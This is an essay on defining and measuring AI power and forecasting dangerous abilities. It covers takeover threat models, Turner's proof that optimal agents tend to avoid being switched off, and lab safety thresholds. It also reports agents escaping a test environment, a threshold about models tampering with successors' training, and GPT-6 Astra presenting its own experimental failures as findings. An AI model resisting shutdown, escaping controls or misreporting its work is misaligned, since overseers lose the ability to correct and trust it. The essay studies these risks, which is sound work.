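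The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also emphasize power, but draw a more optimistic conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. According to a published summary of the essay, they argue that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence, and that the idea of superintelligence fails once one separates a system's capability from its power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

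On this view, a system with brilliant but uneven abilities is as powerful as its access and authority allow, so the sensible response is to control those. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the access its task requires. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they expect people and organizations to remain mostly in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

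Their argument explains why the grain trader is harmless on a sealed computer, but it gives no threshold for deciding which systems need the most control. It is also weaker for hacking than for other skills, because many of the outside limits on an AI are software, like the closed test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped. A model that is good enough at hacking can use that skill alone to get access, and then use the access to gain power.

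The table applies the definitions to three systems: the grain trader that can use its owner's enormous credit, the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and an imaginary program whose only skill is copying itself faster than anyone can delete it.

| Definition | Grain trader | Hugging Face agents | Self-copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | No, the rest of the world still earns more | No, they did not out-hack the rest of the world | Only if it out-hacks everyone else combined |
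| Carlsmith's three properties | No, it lacks strategic awareness | Perhaps, if they hack better than the best people | No, it does not plan |
| Critch and Krueger's prepotence | No, governments could close its accounts | No, they did limited damage | Yes, if it transforms the Earth |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's view | Depends on who lends to it | Depends on the controls around them | Depends on the world's defences |

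Two of these definitions still measure ability relative to people. Bostrom's compares a system with the rest of civilization, and Carlsmith's compares it with the best humans. But both compare particular abilities and set no upper limit on them, so a weak result in vision or working memory cannot offset a strong one in hacking.

### A formula for power

None of these definitions produces a number. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a numerical measure of power for simple artificial worlds. It treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures this ability as the average value an agent can attain over many possible goals.

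Their worlds are Markov decision processes, which researchers commonly use to study agents that learn from rewards. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action takes it to other states with fixed probabilities. A goal is a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to every state. A reward one step in the future counts γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1. The largest total that an agent starting in state *s* can expect to collect is *V\**, and its power there is:

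$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \underset{R}{E}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

*E* is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state, *R*(*s*), because the agent had no control over where it began. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps power on the same scale as the rewards.

Suppose an agent can move to any one of *n* final states, where it will stay forever. The rewards for these states are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent moves to a state with reward *r*, it collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + γ³*r* and so on, which adds up to γ*r*/(1 − γ). The fraction in front cancels everything except *r*. Since the agent will choose the state with the highest reward, its power is the average value of the highest of *n* random numbers. The chance that all *n* numbers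 are below some value *x* is *xⁿ*, so:

$$\text{POWER} = \int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

An agent with one option has a power of 1/2, and an agent with three has 3/4. The table also shows two variations. In one, the agent is incompetent and picks a state at random. In the other, an opponent always closes the agent's favourite state before it can move, so it has to settle for its second choice, which is worth (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) on average. (With only one state, the agent gets nothing.)

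| Final states | Power | Average reward, choosing at random | Average reward, favourite closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The random column shows how this measure differs from everyday ideas of power. The formula measures how much an agent could achieve from a given position if it made the best possible choices, so two agents in the same position have the same power even if one is far more skilled. But the power of a real system also depends on its skill, because options are useless to an agent that can't choose between them. Turner and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect choices in an appendix.

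Turner and colleagues use the measure to examine whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Suppose that one of the three final states is being switched off. With random rewards, that state is best for only a third of goals, so an ideal agent avoids it for the other two-thirds. They prove more general results of this kind and give the video game Pac-Man as an example. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, including those unrelated to the game's usual score. This supports Carlsmith's concern about systems that plan and understand their situation, since such a system could work out that staying switched on would help it.

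The result gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers do not choose goals at random. Power also depends on which goals one counts. If the only goal counted is to be switched off, an agent that is already off has the greatest possible power. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would take power from others.

Nobody can calculate this number for a real system such as Mythos Preview. It would require a complete list of the states the world could be in and the probability that each action would lead from one to another, accounting for how people would respond. Someone would also have to choose and weight a range of goals, then find the best plan for each. For now, the formula mainly helps make the concept precise. An agent's power in this sense does not depend on how quickly it learned or how closely its abilities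 resemble a person's.

### Thresholds that AI companies use

AI companies need criteria they can test before releasing a model, and the leading ones use particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose current version took effect in July, includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars, a pool of perhaps a few hundred such experts worldwide, and harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

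Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold, meaning that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. If the computing power and methods that go into AI normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold to qualify, which is two years' progress in one.

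The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It separates models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier from models that could open new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Neither framework requires a model to have human-like breadth to meet its thresholds.

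A model with uneven abilities can therefore reach a threshold through one exceptional ability, though some thresholds require a broader range. To reach Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, a model must help with the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, so a tool that only designed molecules would probably fall short. Replacing an entire research staff also requires considerable breadth, though only within research.

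One of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to a definition based on power. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it requires only a "moderate" capacity to act independently and deceive. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model would not reach the threshold if it had no access and nobody relied on it.

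Judging whether an AI meets a threshold like this requires more than testing its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from such misalignment if it were present. The report acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

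The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. The version that took effect in February 2026 separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on. Thresholds based on dangerous abilities may therefore correctly identify dangerous models without ensuring that anyone stops building them.

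### Measuring power before it is too late

A company can test whether a model can write an exploit, but it cannot learn from the model alone how much power that ability will bring, because that depends on who uses the model, what they can reach, and how well their targets defend themselves. Carlsmith notes that the skills that bring power can change dramatically as society and technology change. Project Glasswing, which let companies use Mythos Preview to repair their software, was an attempt to cause such a change. Each repaired flaw slightly reduced the power that later models would gain from the same skill.

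An assessment of power therefore goes out of date whenever circumstances change, even if the model stays the same. Regulators would find this awkward, because a developer could comply with a rule and then break it days later when a bank gave the model access to its accounts. But ignoring circumstances would be worse for a system like the grain trader, whose danger comes almost entirely from its owner's credit. A workable compromise is to test abilities before release and reassess power whenever someone gives the system substantially more money, access or authority.

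Timing is a harder problem with prepotence, because by definition people can't stop a prepotent technology once someone has deployed it, so nobody can wait to observe its effects. Critch and Krueger list failing to recognize prepotence in time as one way a catastrophe could begin, and they add that a system might become prepotent only after it was in use. A developer who wants to avoid prepotence therefore has to look for earlier signs. The obvious candidates are abilities like the three Critch and Krueger suggest, so the developer is back to testing for particular dangerous abilities.

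Anthropic has tried to act before the effects appear by setting a research threshold that covers acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had reached this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research. Deciding based on expectations gives people more time to prepare, but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

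### Whether a takeover requires breadth

The most serious objection to these definitions is that they may still depend indirectly on human-relative generality. An AI with one excellent skill may be able to cause a disaster, but to hold power against people who keep changing their methods, it might need the ability to handle novelty that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

In the reading group's comments on *Superintelligence 8*, which covered Bostrom's chapter, one participant raised a case much like the grain trader. The participant worried that an AI that could only trade shares might gather trillions of dollars, which would give its owners dangerous influence. Another replied that the world would never tolerate this, and that governments would shut the electronic markets and make people trade in person, on paper. If that is right, a narrow skill could lose its value just when it became threatening, and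 the AI or its owners would need another skill, such as politics, to continue.

The example of the final states shows why alternatives matter so much against an opponent. If the opponent closes an agent's favourite state, the agent loses a quarter of a point on average if it had three options, but only a tenth if it had nine. Similarly, an AI that could hack, persuade, invent and earn money could switch to another method when people blocked one. This reason for worrying about breadth is different from the argument that a rising floor makes spikes more likely.

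Competition from other AIs strengthens the objection. To defeat everyone else, a single system might have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering. Specialists usually beat generalists in their specialty, and some of the specialists would be AI systems working for the defenders. However, a developer or an AI could train specialized copies of one model and run them together. Carlsmith, like Critch and Krueger, counts a group of interacting programs as a system, so a system might have the breadth a takeover requires even if no single program in it does.

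Critch and Krueger's virus example suggests another way an AI might do without flexible intelligence. A virus can't understand how an immune system is adapting to it, but it makes so many slightly different copies of itself that some survive. Software that copied itself quickly enough might do the same. But the comparison is also evidence that flexible intelligence is needed, because no virus has wiped out humanity, and people can respond to one with quarantines and vaccines that no immune system could invent. Speed alone might let software destroy a great deal before people reacted, but it seems less likely to give it lasting control.

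Bostrom answers that an AI could use one superpower to acquire the rest. A takeover would then require broad abilities, but the danger could begin with a system that excelled only at AI research. Whether the plan would work depends on how much gains in intelligence increase power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that they always do. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans a spectacular increase in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such gain. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith similarly concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

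These examples weaken the case for treating general intelligence as a measure of power, but they don't show that a narrow skill would be a better measure. That depends partly on whether an AI would need several abilities to take over or just one. If any one of Bostrom's six were enough, weakness in the other five would not make an AI safe, but if all six were necessary, weakness in just one would greatly reduce the risk, as long as nobody could supply the missing ability. On Bostrom's account, an AI could use one ability to gain the others, and Critch and Krueger present their three as alternatives. But no AI has tried to take over the world, so there is no direct evidence for either view.

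Assessors who argue that a system cannot take over because a takeover requires broad abilities should therefore name the ability it lacks and explain why a takeover would fail without it. In spring 2026, they could have pointed to the leading models' inability to work out an unfamiliar game. By September, GPT-6 Astra could do that better than most people, so they would have needed to name a different ability.

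## Forecasting a general milestone or separate abilities

An assessor who knows which ability a danger requires still has to judge when AI will have it. Survey forecasts are usually about when AI will match or outdo people in general. The same date applies to the required ability if AI abilities arrive together, but if they arrive years apart, the danger may come long before the general milestone.

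### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The institute questioned a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in contests about world politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, and reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's early surveys. These are reasons to take both groups' answers seriously, but nobody has a comparable record of forecasting technology decades ahead.

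The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025. It can cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

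Those years are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. A forecaster who gave exactly the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and 50% by about 2057. The year 2039 is soon enough to matter to someone now choosing a career.

The panel also forecast a much narrower ability. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected AI to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had probably underestimated how fast this ability was growing.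 The general milestone also requires abilities that may be growing far more slowly, so the forecast of 2050 isn't necessarily too late.

### The first ability and the last

Because the milestone requires success in every occupation, its date depends on the last occupation in which AI succeeds. Suppose AI outdoes every human hacker in 2027 but can't handle a difficult negotiation until 2050. The milestone would arrive in 2050, after hospitals had faced superhuman hacking for 23 years.

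A simple model shows how far apart the dates can be. Imagine ten abilities, each equally likely to arrive at any moment between the start of 2026 and the start of 2036, and each independent of the others. On average, ten random dates divide the ten years into eleven equal stretches, so the expected date of the *k*th arrival is:

$$2026 + \frac{10k}{11}$$

This gives late November 2026 (2026.91) for the first ability and early February 2035 (2035.09) for the last, a gap of more than eight years. If a common cause makes all ten abilities arrive at the same time, there is no gap.

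| What has to arrive | Expected date if independent | Expected date if all arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | Late November 2026 | Start of 2031 |
| One particular ability | Start of 2031 | Start of 2031 |
| More than half of the ten | Mid-June 2031 | Start of 2031 |
| Three particular abilities | Mid-2033 | Start of 2031 |
| All ten | Early February 2035 | Start of 2031 |

Each ability has the same expected date in both columns, so a forecaster could be right about every ability taken alone and still be four years wrong about when the first one would appear.

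Reality probably lies between the two columns. Suppose each ability's delay has a shared part, such as the time needed to build enough computer chips, and a separate part. Suppose also that each part is equally likely to last any length of time up to five years. The first ability then arrives around December 2028 on average and the last around January 2033, so the gap between them shrinks by half.

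Few dangers fit the "any one of the ten" row exactly, because many abilities, such as translating poetry, would harm nobody. An attack on a hospital's computers comes close to requiring one particular ability. Causing an epidemic might require three, or only one if an accomplice supplied the other two. AI companies' safety thresholds mostly concern one ability or a few, as do some forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could speed up AI research even if it couldn't do many other jobs.

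Small changes in a definition can also move the forecast date by years. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick thinks Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. The panel considered a much harder test, which covered nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation. In the model with ten independent abilities, requiring most of them instead of all brings the date forward by more than three and a half years.

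### How closely AI abilities rise together

Researchers usually study how AI abilities are connected by looking for a general factor that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores on many tests. Krakauer found that this factor weakened after 2024, but had data on very few models. Larger collections of scores show a strong general factor. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found that the factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI found about half in a collection of newer and more varied tests.

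These shares come from different methods and tests, so their order means little. Together they make it unlikely that AI abilities develop independently, as in the first column of the table. But the shares may exaggerate how closely abilities are connected, because the models come from different years. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, early language models were bad at nearly everything and recent ones are good at much more, so even unrelated skills are correlated. As Epoch AI points out, METR's data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

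A high correlation also doesn't mean that two abilities reach a dangerous level at the same time. One could get there ten years after the other even if the two were perfectly correlated. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far each ability is from a dangerous level, as well as whether they rise together.

The cause of the general factor also matters. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund work on all of them at once. In that world, an ability no customer pays for could lag for years, and a company or government could push a dangerous ability far ahead of the rest.

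Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent one in a smaller pattern that it named "Claudiness". Some Claude models were better at long, independent tasks than expected from their general level but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known priorities. The pattern was barely distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI suggests that an unusual benchmark that developers had not trained for would be a better test. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a benchmark in the spring of 2026, and models scored near zero, as one would expect in a contingent world. The near-perfect scores that followed could mean either that a deep ability had finally extended to the games or that developers had worked on similar games.

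### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks in one version according to Epoch AI, relies on the general factor. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for every model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope α for every benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known results as closely as possible:

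$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its example compares WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original grid puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

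| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The best index score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. At that pace, the leading models would go from failing most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to solving most of them in under eleven months, but would need more than two years to do the same on WeirdML. Steady general progress can therefore produce sudden gains on some tests. Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. If one is 20 points harder than another, the leading models would reach 50% on it about 16 months later, even if a single capability explained both scores perfectly.

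*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. An Epoch AI analysis found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before, around when developers were turning to models that reason at length. But gaining twice as many points in a year doesn't necessarily mean gaining twice as much ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. On both scales, the spacing between scores depends on the statistical model.

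The overall score can also rank models in the wrong order for a particular purpose. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. Fable was therefore the more important model to watch for anyone worried about automated programming. Some systems can't appear on the index, because a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. A DNA model like Evo 2, which can't take language tests, would have no score however dangerous its designs were.

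*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to overcome some of these limits by estimating four abilities separately and including people as test-takers. A single scale could not fit both people and models, because most people solve nearly all the grid puzzles but do little better than guessing on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. One of the four abilities, answering older and easier questions, had too few recent results to forecast, and the forecasts for the other three gave very different dates.

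| Ability | Leading models in late August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group, including committees of experts | Already passed |
| Long tasks on a computer | About level with a skilled generalist | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | Above the average person, below experts | Level with experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |

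Every model in the data since 2023 scored above all the human groups on the science scale. On one test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, experts scored 60.5% and the best model scored 87.5%. So at least one ability relevant to a serious danger came years before the others, even though models' scores on different tests correlate strongly. The models' lead is less alarming than it looks because these tests mostly reward remembering facts from a whole field, and no expert knows all of biology.

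The projections are shaky because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and four of the ten runs of the calculation placed people differently. In those four runs, the leading models were still worse than the average person at abstract puzzles. Even the latest projected date in the table is more than 20 years before the panel's median for AGI. Part of this gap must exist because the two groups were forecasting different things, since passing a test that stands for an ability is much easier than doing every job that uses it.

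### Whether automated research will fill the gaps

In an October 2025 talk, Toner explains why AI may remain unable to do some of those jobs for a long time. One reason is that some work is hard to check. For example, nobody can tell whether a business strategy was right until years later. Toner also mentions planning a child's summer around camps, friends and reviews, which doesn't require great intelligence but has no obvious right answer to train on.

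Toner also points out that a model can only use the information someone can give it. A programmer can paste in an entire code base. But one of her colleagues, who manages research funds at Georgetown University, has to know which guidance is out of date, which official can approve an exception, and how to stay on good terms with that official. A developer who collected all of this knowledge for Georgetown would probably have to start again for the next university.

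Some work that people do by talking also depends on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds that they don't quite work and tries again. An older colleague could advise him over a video call, so giving the advice would count as a mental task under many definitions of AGI, including the panel's. But the colleague learned what to say from decades of handling equipment.

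If Toner is right, the panel's milestone could be far off while AI transforms or endangers much of the world. She says lasting jaggedness is compatible with severe disruption soon and with AI eventually surpassing people at everything. She therefore wants forecasters to pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. The order matters for defence. If all abilities improved evenly, people who wanted to use AI to protect computers or detect epidemics could wait for better models. If progress is uneven, they have to work on those uses now, because defensive abilities may otherwise lag.

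Other people expect the gaps to close once AI can do AI research, because it could then work out how to improve at whatever it was bad at. Toner thinks they may be right. Suppose AI research is one of the ten abilities, arrives at the start of 2029 and brings all the missing ones within a year. The last ability, and with it the general milestone, would then arrive by the start of 2030 instead of early 2035. The dangers from abilities that arrived before 2029 would still come just as early, and people would have less time between those dangers and the rest.

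METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is the best evidence so far of how much AI speeds up its own development. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR also acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

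METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. This may be right about the pace of research, but it doesn't settle the dispute over jaggedness, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which Toner expects AI to master early. Showing that automated research fills the gaps in AI's abilities would require evidence of faster progress in work that is hard to check. The research might produce such progress indirectly, for example by finding a better way to train models on vague goals, but doubling the speed of progress on programming tests is weak evidence that it has.

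### Index scores and finished work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure some of that harder work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete, and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although its AGI score was 57 out of 100, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). Someone who used that score to estimate how much paid work GPT-5 could do would have greatly overestimated it.

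In April 2026, MIT FutureTech wrote in *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. On 9 November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on such projects, the equivalent of completing about 99 of them. Anthropic gave scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those two models had tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, only about five points above them, but completed nearly twice as many projects.

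This is evidence against the strongest version of Toner's view, since freelance work is much less tidy than a mathematics contest and AI improved at it very quickly. But a freelance project comes with written instructions and ends with files that a client can inspect, and it doesn't require knowing which official at Georgetown can approve an exception.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on all of these tasks if a person had submitted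 it.

A capable model can still fail at practical work. When Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Mollick saw a milder case when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but Mollick reports that it noticed none of them itself.

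In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly level at the top of its index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. With so few tasks, some of the gap may be luck. Still, it is large for two models with nearly the same index score, and the index would have been little help to an employer choosing between them.

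According to Hong and colleagues, benchmarks can overrate practical ability because benchmark designers often want to distinguish new models from older ones, not from people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. Epoch's tasks underrate practical ability, though by less. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, so the average no longer includes the work that AI has already taken over.

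A general score can therefore overstate or understate a danger, depending on which abilities the danger requires. GPT-5.5's ARC-AGI-3 score understated the danger from its hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra's index score would overstate the danger if someone took it to mean that the model could run a year-long research programme without help. A model that mistakes its own errors for discoveries would probably also struggle to hide a complicated plan from investigators. But these failures protect less against misuse, since a person can correct the model's mistakes, as Mollick did.

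Forecasters who care about one danger can often measure the relevant ability directly. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best model anyone could download was about as good at cybersecurity as the leading private models had been six or seven months earlier. If that lag holds, then after a company announces that its private model has a new hacking ability, a hospital has roughly half a year to fix its systems before anyone can download a model with the same ability. This estimate doesn't depend on whether AI can do every office job by 2050.

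## The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on benchmarks that people design and that developers have to replace when models become too capable for them. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for tracking AI by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure requires neither benchmarks nor human test-takers. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and to cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

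### How perplexity works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, across a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Pachocki's measure applies to the model at the end of pretraining.

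Suppose a model reads "The price of", and the next three pieces turn out to be "wheat", "rose" and "again". The model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and its perplexity converts the loss back into an ordinary number:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

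Here the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 = 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely pieces. If it had given each correct piece a probability of 1/2, its loss would have been 0.69 and its perplexity 2. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, but no model can achieve this on real text because some of it, such as a random password, is unpredictable.

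A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a piece of text takes one bit to store if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the model gave it 1/8. Anyone with the same model can recover the text exactly. Pachocki thinks modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor, rather than on separate techniques for separate abilities. This resembles Epoch AI's "deep" world. If he is right, developers can measure something close to the cause of AI's general progress by measuring compression.

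### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI measures perplexity on a part of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) and *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) report the loss values in the table. The other two columns follow from these values if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column gives the probability that a model with this loss would assign to each correct piece if it gave them all the same probability.

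| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that produced major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

The differences are small, but they accompanied a large change in what the models could do. The models were predicting code, much of which is easy to predict, so the remaining improvement has to come from the hard parts. According to Faisal, Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8.

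Under the proposal, each company would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross the first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki had argued in an earlier essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Publishing the figures helped OpenAI's competitors judge its progress, but he judged that shared safety measures were more urgent.

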